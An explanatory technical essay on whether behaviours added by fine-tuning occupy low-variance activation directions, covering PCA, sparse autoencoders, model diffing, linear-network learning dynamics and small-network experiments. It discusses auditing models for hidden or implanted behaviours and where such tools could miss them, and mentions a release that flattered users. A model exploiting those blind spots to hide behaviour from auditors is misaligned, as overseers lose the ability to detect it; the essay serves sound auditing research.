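# Training order and what interpretability can see after fine-tuning

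## The question and the tools

Fine-tuning is the further training that developers give a language model after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. Much of what users notice about a chat assistant comes from fine-tuning, including its manner, its refusals, and occasionally a habit nobody intended. Interpretability research studies the numbers inside such models, and one of its uses is auditing. An auditor has copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning and wants to know what the fine-tuning added.

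Running the two copies side by side on a list of prompts can miss a change. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on comparing models, the change may appear only in rare contexts that nobody anticipated, so the auditor has to search for the right prompt. A June 2025 research post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, opens with OpenAI's release of an update that flattered users absurdly, a problem that inspecting the model's internals might have caught earlier.

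Whether such a look would succeed depends on the tools, and there is some reason for doubt. One hypothesis is that pretraining fixes most of a network's internal representations, so behaviour learned later may have to use directions along which the network's internal numbers vary little. The most common unsupervised tools (those given no hint of what to look for) are scored on how much variance they account for. If the hypothesis is right, these tools reveal least about the part of the model that the auditor most wants to see.

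### The stages of training

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that completes a phrase about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text.

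Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss but changes the data. The model trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns the question-and-answer format.

Preference training works on whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers train a second network (the reward model) to score answers as those people would, and a reinforcement learning algorithm pushes the language model towards higher scores. A penalty on the divergence between the new model's output probabilities and the old one's keeps the model near its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, it minimises

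−log σ( β log[π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)] − β log[π(r|x)/π₀(r|x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the starting point holds the model back. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability, relative to the start, than the rejected one does.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check. The model gets a reward of 1 if its mathematical answer is correct or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Developers often drop the divergence penalty here, as Lambert notes, partly because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model.

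*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models. Base training of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days. SFT, DPO and RLVR together took about nine days, including repeated runs to choose settings. Proportions like these make the hypothesis plausible at first, because the late stages look like small adjustments to a finished model.

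Two facts complicate that picture. First, the Olmo team put instruction data and worked-out reasoning into midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens that comes before any official fine-tuning, so the model began learning "late" behaviour early. Second, the late stages are growing, so a stage that comes late isn't necessarily small. By Lambert's count, DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used only about 5% of its compute for post-training, but the reinforcement learning alone for Olmo 3.1 Think ran for about four weeks on some 200 GPUs. Lambert expects the trend to continue.

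### Activations and their variance

At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that researchers often use for interpretability research, this vector has 2,304 entries. A direction is a unit vector in that space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". Much interpretability work relies on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction, and that the activation has a larger component along that direction when the feature is present.

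An activation's component along any direction varies from token to token across a corpus of text. The variance explained by a feature is the share of the activations' total variance, over a stated set of inputs, that the feature's value predicts. A direction is low-variance if activations vary little along it over the inputs examined, regardless of how it affects behaviour.

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by this quantity. It subtracts the mean activation, finds the direction of greatest variance, then finds the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that much of the interesting information depends on context and that variance alone cannot capture it. They also point out that real features overlap, while PCA's directions must be perpendicular.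 In a benchmark they cite, PCA did worse than most baselines both at detecting concepts and at steering (adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations to see how the output changes).

A small calculation shows how far variance and importance can come apart. Suppose a feature adds length a to the activation on a fraction p of inputs and adds nothing on the rest. The mean along its direction is pa and the mean square is pa², so the variance is

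pa² − p²a² = p(1−p)a².

An early feature with a = 4 and p = 0.5 has variance 4, while a late feature with a = 1 and p = 0.01 has variance 0.0099. If the two are independent, orthogonal and make up the whole activation, the late feature accounts for about 0.25% of the total variance, and PCA ranks it last.

This arithmetic leaves out what later layers do with a feature. If they multiply the early direction by 0.5 and the late one by 10 to compute some output, the early feature contributes 2 when it fires and the late one contributes 10. The late feature then decides the output whenever it fires, which is on one input in a hundred.

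Under this formula, a feature that fires on 99% of inputs has the same variance as one that fires on 1%, for the same a. At p = 1 the variance is zero for any a, so a constant shift, the same vector added to every activation, has no variance however large it is. PCA removes it when it subtracts the mean. Variance also depends on the corpus as well as the model. If half of the auditor's inputs activated the late feature, its variance would rise to 0.25 and its share to nearly 6%. If all of them did, both would be zero.

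Whether a feature's share of the variance is low depends on what it is compared with. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space, an equal share would be about 0.04% per direction, so a feature with 0.25% would be well above average. It ranks last in the example because the example has only two directions. The practical question is whether a given tool, with a given budget, can detect a feature with that share.

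### What a sparse autoencoder pays for

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has largely displaced PCA for finding features that nobody has named in advance. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, and there are usually several times more latents than dimensions. For an activation h, an encoder computes the latents' values z, a decoder turns them into a reconstruction ĥ, and training minimises the average over a corpus of

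‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The squared error term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term is λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values, and it pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hold the dictionary directions at unit length because otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink z and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making z any sparser. Newer versions replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents.

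Suppose a latent points exactly along a feature's direction, and ignore constant terms. Each time the feature fires, a latent value of z adds (a − z)² + λz to the loss, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2 if a > λ/2. Compared with having no such latent, this lowers the average loss over the corpus by p(a − λ/2)². For the same two features, with λ = 0.5, a latent for the early feature lowers the loss by about 7.03 and a latent for the late feature by about 0.0056, a ratio of 1,250 to 1.

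Unlike a reading of the top few principal components, an SAE still benefits from representing the late feature. Rarity makes the reduction in the SAE's loss smaller but never turns it into an increase, because the penalty also applies only when the latent fires. A big enough dictionary with enough training should therefore find the late feature. But real dictionaries have finitely many entries, and a rare feature supplies few examples to learn from, so it tends to be left out in favor of more common ones. A feature whose a is below λ/2 gets no latent, however often it fires.

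### Comparing two models

An auditor with both copies of the model can compare them instead of explaining either one in full, a method called model diffing. LessWrong's *Model Diffing* traces the term to an account of interpretability researcher Chris Olah's views and credits Anthropic's interpretability team with popularizing it. Programmers similarly review a software update by reading only the lines that changed. Anthropic likens auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for a security flaw when a diff tool would have narrowed the search to 50.

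One family of methods compares activations. The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's on the same input, at the same layer and token. An auditor can average it, run PCA on it or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on it. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs both models' activations from one shared set of latents, and the auditor looks for latents that matter to only one model.

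The other family compares weights. Subtracting the base model's weight matrix from the fine-tuned model's gives the weight difference, ΔW, which requires no corpus. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest singular direction of each ΔW. The paper tests it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour. The method did much better than earlier ones when the behaviour came from training on synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline when the behaviour came from imitating transcripts. Because its success depended on how the behaviour was trained in, these results don't support a general verdict on the method. Other methods, such as *Diff Mining*, compare only output probabilities.

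In the worked example, subtraction helps a lot. If fine-tuning changed only the late feature, the early feature cancels and the late one makes up all of the activation difference, though its variance is still 0.0099. Real fine-tuning may also change the early feature. If it strengthens that feature slightly, from 4 to 4.4, the difference also contains a component of length 0.4 on half of the inputs, with variance 0.04, and the late feature's share of the variance drops to about 20%. That is still eighty times its 0.25% share before subtraction.

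A method that has to reconstruct both models in full lacks this advantage. The early feature counts twice, with variance 4 in the base model and 4.84 in the fine-tuned one, so the late feature's share of the total variance is about 0.11%, less than half its share in a single model.

The choice of method matters even more when fine-tuning shifts activations by a constant. The average activation difference shows this shift directly, but PCA on the same differences removes it by subtracting the average.

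### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis is really a chain of separate claims:

- The claim about learning order is that what a network learns late gets little variance in its activations.
- The claim about single-model tools is that unsupervised methods applied to one model neglect whatever has little variance.
- The claim about comparisons is that methods which compare two models inherit this neglect.

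Each link needs its own evidence. Late features might have plenty of variance, in which case PCA's bias toward high-variance directions would not hide them from an auditor. Or they might have little variance and be missed by single-model tools, but still show up with plain subtraction.

The best-known evidence on the first two claims comes from small networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report an easy feature and a hard feature of its input, both without error on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, and only the easy feature formed clusters in the top principal components. Features that a network learns first tend to explain more variance. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it, so order is only part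 of the explanation. At least for PCA, this evidence supports the single-model claim more strongly than the claim about order.

The evidence on comparisons is already mixed. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* explains that crosscoder training favours latents shared by both models over latents that serve only the fine-tuned model, because a shared latent reduces two reconstruction errors while taking up one place in the dictionary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing crosscoders perform poorly after narrow fine-tuning, meaning further training on data that all share one subject or quirk. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* shows that simple methods do well on narrowly fine-tuned models. The activation difference on the first few tokens of random text was enough to recover the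 general content of the training data. The claim about comparisons therefore seems unlikely to hold for model diffing as a whole, though it may well hold for particular methods.

The hypothesis would also fail to apply if fine-tuning added no new direction and only made an old feature fire in new places. Barez and colleagues include such changes among the things model diffing should find. Lambert describes a related "elicitation" view, that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, though he thinks it fits light fine-tuning better than today's compute-heavy kind. A behaviour that reuses an old direction can have as much variance as that direction ever had, so the auditor's difficulty is noticing that the direction's use has changed.

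### Three meanings of "low variance"

Writers on this subject use "low variance" and similar phrases for different quantities, and one can be low when another is not. In the worked example, the phrase means that activations vary little over a corpus. How much they vary depends on the model, the layer and the inputs.

In a different sense, which concerns weights, the principal directions of a matrix are the singular vectors with the largest singular values, the directions that the matrix stretches most. A finding that fine-tuning changes weights away from the base matrix's principal directions is not necessarily a finding about low-variance activations, because activations also depend on the inputs. For example, a matrix might multiply one input coordinate by 10 and another by 1. If the inputs have variance 0.01 along the first coordinate and 100 along the second, the outputs have variance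 1 and 100, so the variance along the matrix's principal direction is a hundredth of the variance along the minor one.

The same holds for a weight change. The simplest kind projects the input x onto a unit vector v and adds the result, scaled by s, to the output along another unit vector u. Its contribution to the output has variance s² times the variance of x along v. This variance does not depend on the singular values of the original matrix, so a change that avoids every principal direction of the weights can still have a large effect on the activations.

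The remaining sense is a small share of the difference between two models. A chat-tuned model differs from its base in tone, format, refusals and much else, so one bad habit may be a small part of the difference even if its variance over a corpus is sizable. In a model with a single implanted quirk, by contrast, the quirk may make up most of the difference even if it is barely detectable in the model's activations as a whole.

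## Deep linear networks: learning order and variance

A deep linear network has several layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. It is far simpler than a language model, but its training equations have exact solutions, so we can test the claim that what a network learns late gets little variance using algebra alone. In a two-layer version, the first weight matrix W₁ turns an input x into a hidden activation h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. Multiplying W₂ by W₁ gives a single matrix that computes the same output, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. But it changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights.

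### Why strong patterns come first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved these equations for whitened inputs, which have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. We also assume that the inputs have zero mean. The matrix of correlations between inputs and targets then determines everything the network can learn. Singular value decomposition splits that matrix into patterns, each linking one input direction v to one output direction u with a strength s. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates this with a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The pattern that separates animals from plants is stronger than the patterns that separate bird from fish and tree from flower.

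Suppose each pattern has a hidden direction to itself, with weight w₁ leading in and w₂ leading out. The network has then learned the pattern to strength a = w₁w₂. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the weights obey

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so each square is a, and

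τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up as a rises, and slows again near s. From a starting value a₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

which reaches half strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If two patterns with s = 4 and s = 1 both start from a = 0.01, the strong one reaches half its final strength at about 0.75τ, when the weak one is still at 0.04. The weak one reaches half its final strength at about 2.3τ, long after the strong one is almost fully learned. Saxe and colleagues found that these curves also approximate training from small random weights, where the patterns don't start out separated. A network with tanh units behaved similarly on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

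The weight into the hidden layer is w₁ = √a and the input has variance 1 along v, so the hidden activation has variance a along the pattern's direction. The two patterns end with variances of 4 and 1, which are 80% and 20% of the total.

The pattern that the network learns later has less variance because it is weaker, and its weakness is also why the network learns it later. In a network with only one layer of weights, patterns can differ in variance without differing in learning time. The 2018 paper shows that each pattern in such a network follows τ db/dt = s − b, so from a start near zero both patterns reach half their final strength at about 0.69τ, even though their final strengths are 4 and 1.

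### Training the weak pattern first

Testing the effect of order itself requires keeping the patterns' strengths fixed and changing which pattern the network is trained on first. In principle, this could have a lasting effect on the hidden layer, because many different hidden layers can produce the same outputs. If w₁ is ten times smaller and w₂ ten times larger, the output stays the same while the pattern's hidden variance falls a hundredfold. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of such solutions for two-layer linear networks. To show how much the hidden layer can vary, they picked weights that perfectly solve a task about categories of living things while the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

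Gradient flow can't reach all of these solutions from a given start, however. Let Σxx be the input covariance, Σyx the covariance of targets with inputs, and G = Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx the part of the task that the network has yet to learn. The training equations are τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀG and τ dW₂/dt = GW₁ᵀ, and therefore

τ d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt = W₁GᵀW₂ + W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ = τ d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt.

The difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ never changes, because the terms containing G cancel. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this proof. The data enter only through G, so the difference stays the same even if the training data change halfway through.

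Now suppose the weights start balanced, meaning that the difference is zero, and let M = W₂W₁ be the map that the network ends with. Then

MᵀM = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

W₁ᵀW₁ is the only positive semidefinite square root of MᵀM, so M determines it. With whitened inputs, the hidden covariance is W₁W₁ᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W₁ᵀW₁. These are the nonzero singular values of M. Two balanced networks that end with the same map therefore end with the same hidden variances, whichever pattern each learned first. If the inputs aren't white, M and the input covariance still determine the variances, but the variances no longer equal the singular values of M.

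This conclusion about order is derived here from the conserved difference; Dominé and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. The nearest published result is in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, by Braun, Dominé and colleagues. They prove that the final W₁ᵀW₁ depends only on the task, assuming whitened inputs, balanced starting weights, a task and a starting map of full rank, and a technical condition on how the task and map line up. From this they conclude that when a network learns several tasks in sequence, each new task completely overwrites the starting weights.

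Suppose we first train on only the weak pattern from the earlier example for 5τ, with the strong pattern's target set to zero. The weak pattern reaches a strength of 0.996. We then restore the strong pattern's target and train on both, and the strong pattern reaches half strength about 0.76τ later. The network again ends with a variance of 4 for the strong pattern and 1 for the weak one, but this time the pattern learned later has four times the variance of the one learned earlier.

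The second stage has to keep training the weak pattern from the first stage. If the new data give that pattern a target of zero, its strength falls from about 1 to about 0.09 over another 5τ, and the network ends with a different map. Fine-tuning data seldom cover everything in pretraining, so this condition is restrictive.

### Unbalanced weights and the lazy regime

Dominé and colleagues also solved the case in which one layer starts out larger than the other, with W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI. A pattern of strength s then ends with hidden variance

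√(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2.

| λ | Variance, s = 4 | Variance, s = 1 | Variance, no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (large first layer) | 20.77 | 20.05 | 20 |
| −2 | 5.12 | 2.41 | 2 |
| 0 (balanced) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 20 (large second layer) | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0 |

At either extreme, the network is in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move relative to their size and the features hardly change. Training mostly adjusts how the network combines the features it started with. In the rich regime, which includes the balanced case, the hidden features reorganise to fit the task. With λ = −20, the hidden layer has a variance of 20 in every direction before training, and learning the strong pattern adds less than 1. With λ = 20, the first layer contains a small but structured representation of the task, which the large second layer amplifies.

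At these extremes, all patterns approach their final strength along the same exponential curve, 1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ), so the network no longer learns stronger patterns before weaker ones. A behaviour can therefore have very little variance, or be indistinguishable from existing variance, without having been learned late.

Large initial weights alone don't make a network lazy. Braun and colleagues showed in the prior-knowledge paper that networks with large balanced initial weights learn quickly, along near-exponential curves, and still end with the same hidden structure as networks that start with small balanced weights.

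A uniform imbalance doesn't make order matter either. It stays constant during training, and for a map of full rank the same algebra gives W₁ᵀW₁ from M and λ. Order could matter if the imbalance differs between hidden units. Suppose w₂² − w₁² is 2 in one unit and −2 in another. If the strong pattern uses the first unit and the weak pattern the second, the formula gives variances of 3.12 and 2.41. If the patterns swap units, the variances are 5.12 and 0.41. The two networks have the same input-output map and the same conserved difference, so which one training produces could depend on training history.

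Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) report a similar result in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*. Their network added the outputs of two parallel pathways, each with four layers of weights. When they stopped one pathway from learning for the first 150 epochs, the other pathway took over every pattern and kept them. The same interruption from epoch 750 to 900 had a negligible effect, and one in the middle of training affected only the patterns that the network had not yet learned. The network as a whole learned the same map every time, but an interpretability tool trained on one pathway would have found quite different patterns depending on when the interruption came.

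### Other ways for order to matter

Stopping training early is the simplest way to leave a new pattern with low variance. Suppose a network has fully learned one pattern of strength 1, and fine-tuning introduces another of equal strength at a = 0.01. If training stops after 2τ, the new pattern has a variance of only about 0.36, but the network also expresses it at about 36% of full strength. Early stopping therefore doesn't produce the case that would worry an auditor most, in which a behaviour is fully present in the output but has little variance inside the network.

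The training data may also fail to determine the final map. In a second experiment, Kleinman and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network to fill in a 100-by-100 matrix from 2,000 of its entries. They trained it first on a more complex matrix (rank 10) and then on the target (rank 5). If the first stage lasted long enough, the network made larger errors on the target's unseen entries. The effect disappeared with 4,000 entries and never occurred in a single-layer network. The conservation argument compares networks that end with the same map, whereas here a different training history led to a different map. Fine-tuning a language model looks more like the 2,000-entry case, since the data can't specify what the model should do with every possible prompt.

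Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, also changes the variances, but its effect depends on each pattern's strength, regardless of when the network learns it. Adding a decay term of size γ to the balanced equations makes each pattern settle at s − γ, or at zero if s is below γ. With γ = 0.5, the final variances are 3.5 and 0.5, so the stronger pattern's variance goes from four times the weaker one's to seven times.

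Weight decay also tends to erase a network's history, since a theorem by Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, implies that it shrinks any imbalance between the layers exponentially. According to *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the noise from training on random batches has a similar effect. The noise takes time to act, however. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, ordinary stochastic gradient descent approximately preserves the conserved quantities, with an error that scales with the square of the step size.

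The choice of optimiser is a more serious gap in the argument. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Marcotte and colleagues examined a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In two-layer linear networks, they found no conserved quantity except when every layer has a single unit. The proof that order leaves no trace starts from a conserved quantity, so it fails without one. The argument therefore can't rule out that order matters under Adam, though this doesn't show that it does.

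The proof also doesn't cover nonlinear networks. With ReLU units, gradient flow conserves the balance of each hidden unit, but not the whole matrix. In Braun and colleagues' simulations of tanh and ReLU networks, the weights quickly became unbalanced, and the linear theory no longer predicted how much a network would forget. The proof therefore doesn't rule out effects like the one Lampinen and colleagues measured, where teaching a hard feature first narrowed its variance gap with an easy one.

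### How far fine-tuning resembles this

Fine-tuning starts from large, organised weights, so "late" has a different meaning in these equations. Suppose pretraining has left a balanced network with one pattern of strength 4, and the fine-tuning data keep that pattern and add a new output of strength 1. If the new output depends on an unused input direction, the earlier calculation applies, so its strength grows slowly at first and reaches half its final value at 2.3τ, and its final hidden variance is 1.

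If the late behaviour depends on the old input direction instead, the two outputs share one hidden direction. The singular value of the combined map is √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.12, so the late behaviour adds only 0.12 to the variance of a direction that was already strong. It also reaches half strength quickly, in about 0.17τ, because the hidden direction already exists and the network only has to attach a new output to it. This again follows from the formulas above and is not a published result. A late behaviour can therefore have a small effect on variance without occupying a low-variance direction.

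Prior knowledge doesn't always help. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, a network that had learned a family tree of living things learned a colour hierarchy for the same items no faster than a network starting from random weights of similar size. Swapping two neighbouring items in the tree, such as the two fish, slowed learning drastically because the network had to undo a pattern before learning its reverse.

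Whether real fine-tuning is lazy seems to depend on its settings. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning isn't always lazy, but that penalizing distance from the pretrained weights can keep it lazy. The divergence penalty in RLHF applies to output probabilities instead of weights, though reinforcement learning may constrain weight changes in other ways. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), a simple model of sparse regression stayed close to its pretrained features when the learning rate was small. When the learning rate was large, it forgot pretrained features that the new task didn't need.

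Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) give the fullest theory of the two stages so far in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They study diagonal linear networks, in which every input coordinate has its own weights and doesn't mix with the others. They prove that, of the many solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one that minimizes a certain penalty. Depending on the initial weights, coordinates that pretraining used can add less to this penalty than new ones. At one extreme, the network reuses old features almost unchanged. At another, it learns a few features regardless of pretraining. A third setting gives neither benefit. Some initial weights partly combine the first two benefits, but none give both in full. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) likewise finds that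 the coordinates pretraining used, and the signs it gave them, bias later learning.

Anguita and colleagues also tested the theory on image classifiers, which they pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two more. With weight scales chosen according to the theory, fine-tuning concentrated the last layer's variance in fewer dimensions, which stayed aligned with the pretrained ones. If late learning were pushed into low-variance directions, we would expect nearly the opposite. But this is only weak evidence about chat models, because the new task was tiny and closely related to the old one. In the theory, the output weights are also reset before fine-tuning, which developers of chat models normally don't do.

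New features can still form alongside old ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a limit in which the pretrained features stay fixed while one new feature starts small and grows, assuming that the features to be learned are orthogonal. The output weights of the old features keep changing, and early on they compensate for the missing feature. If fine-tuning stopped then, the old features would be producing part of the network's new behaviour, and a search for a new feature could find almost nothing.

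## Small networks taught features in a chosen order

The proof that order leaves no trace covers only linear networks. Testing the claim about learning order in ordinary networks requires an experiment that controls the order. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ran the most direct one in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to output several features of an input, checked that the networks had learned all of them, and measured how much of the variance in the networks' representations each feature explained.

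### One easy feature and one hard one

Their main network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, with four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. It takes 32 binary inputs (the paper's appendix gives 64) and has two outputs. One output is for the easy feature, the value of a single bit. The other is for the hard feature, the sum of four different bits modulo 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. The remaining bits are random noise. The researchers copied the easy bit onto four inputs so that both features would involve the same number of inputs, though a single copy gave similar results.

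The sum is hard because any three of its bits together give no information about the answer. A linear network can't learn it, so the equations for deep linear networks don't apply. But a linear classifier can read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before the network is trained.

In other respects the two features are closely matched. They are statistically independent, each is present in half of the examples, and each has its own output with the same kind of loss. The trained networks output both features with perfect accuracy on new inputs. So if one feature ends up with more variance, it can't be because that feature contributes more to the output.

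To measure a feature's variance, let φ(I) be the activation of the last hidden layer for input I, with the mean subtracted. A linear regression predicts this activation from the feature's value alone. If φ̂(I) is the prediction, the variance explained is

R² = 1 − E‖φ(I) − φ̂(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²,

where E is the average over inputs. The researchers fit the regression on one set of inputs and computed R² on another. For a yes-or-no feature, the regression has only two predictions to make: the average activation when the feature is present and the average when it is absent. If these differ by a vector of length a, the feature again explains a variance of p(1−p)a², where p is the fraction of inputs on which it is present.

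The easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, so the easy feature's two averages are about three times as far apart as the hard one's.

The learning curves show that an early head start doesn't fully explain this gap. The network masters the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance keeps growing long afterwards, and grows noticeably while accuracy on the hard feature is improving fastest. Lampinen and colleagues found a partial explanation in the 64 units of the last hidden layer in a single run. The units that ended up carrying the most variance for the hard feature had started out carrying the most for the easy feature. As they took on the hard feature, their response to the easy one grew too.

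Subtracting an early checkpoint's activations from a late one's would therefore not isolate the new feature.

### Changing the order

To separate the effects of order and difficulty, the researchers used three training schedules. Some networks learned both features together. Others trained on the easy feature until they converged, then on both. The rest did the same but started with the hard feature.

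Starting with the easy feature changed little, because networks learn it first anyway. When networks were taught the hard feature first, the gap in variance between the two features narrowed but didn't close. The hard feature had more variance at first, but the easy feature overtook it soon after the networks started to learn the easy one, and finished with more.

That result only partly supports the claim about learning order. Networks with the same accuracy on the same two features had different hidden layers depending on which feature they learned first. But features learned later did not always have low variance, even in an experiment designed to detect an effect of order.

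Part of the remaining gap comes from how the regression counts variance. A network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, and the intermediate steps may not resemble the answer. A natural way to compute the hard feature is to count how many of the four bits are on, then check whether the count is odd. If a hidden unit stores the count, its average value is 2 whether the answer is odd or even, so the hard feature explains none of the unit's variance, even though the unit is used only to compute that feature.

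Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a second regression. They gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four bits its own label and predicted the activations from those labels. This captures anything in the hidden layer that depends on the four bits alone, including the count. When networks learned both features together, the easy feature still led by a wide margin. When networks learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard inputs were slightly ahead. The researchers conclude that the gap arises both because networks learn hard features later and because hard features have more possible representations.

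However, the second regression overstates the variance due to the hard feature, because it also counts variance from the four bits that isn't used to compute their sum, such as a leftover trace of one bit's value. The appendix shows that this extra variance can be substantial, since the 16 patterns explain more variance than the easy feature does even before training. The second regression's estimate, under which the gap vanishes, is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much of the hidden layer serves the hard feature.

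### Prevalence and competition

How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, the networks learned two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks again learned all four accurately, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a common feature in effect receives more gradient updates, so the network learns it earlier.

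Part of this effect is arithmetic, though. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. Even if both features shifted the activations by the same distance, the rare one would have 36% as much variance. Low prevalence can therefore reduce a feature's variance without changing how the network represents it.

With four features of mixed difficulty, the effects were graded. Adding easy features reduced the variance of harder ones, while adding hard features increased the variance of easier ones. A feature's variance therefore depends on its difficulty, when it is learned, and what else the network has learned. Greater depth and smaller initial weights widened the gap somewhat, while layer width hardly mattered.

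### What PCA and similarity scores miss

The variance gap directly affects principal component analysis (PCA). When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of the last hidden layer, the network's accuracy on the easy feature remained perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components. The output layer has only two outputs, so it uses only two directions in the hidden layer, and two components would have been enough for both features if PCA chose directions by their effect on the output. Dropping the top components instead harmed the easy feature first.

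A feature that appears by the fourth component of 64 is easy to find by looking at the first ten. But a hard feature could be harder to find in networks with more features. In networks with one, two, three and four easy features, the hard feature appeared on the third, fourth, fifth and sixth component respectively. Lampinen and colleagues tested no more than four easy features, but they expect that in a network with hundreds of features, easier ones would swamp some complex but important ones in any typical plot.

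Language models also predict much worse when their activations are reduced to the high-variance directions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, two of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the activation variance after the third block of layers. Projecting the activations onto those two dimensions ruins the model's predictions. The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, but reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across directions. That would make importance roughly proportional to variance, so the formula doesn't explain the paper's own finding. The finding supports the claim about single-model tools but has no bearing on learning order.

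In the small networks, a feature that accounted for little of the variance in activations could still have a strong causal effect on the networks' answers. The researchers took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, and added or subtracted multiples of that vector. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input, and affected its answers about the other feature only when the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected from its lower variance, because its two average activations are closer together. The output is therefore more sensitive to each unit of movement along the hard direction.

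Comparisons between whole networks can go wrong in a different way. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between a network's activations for each pair of inputs in a set, repeats this for a second network, and correlates the two lists of distances. Two networks that both computed hard sums scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features, although ideally networks that compute the same features should score highest. Using cosine distance or rank correlation gave much the same result.

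Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, found that networks trained on an easy and a hard feature most resemble networks that use only the easy one. Easy features were also more consistent from one training run to the next. Braun and colleagues proved that linear networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute similar functions with different representations.

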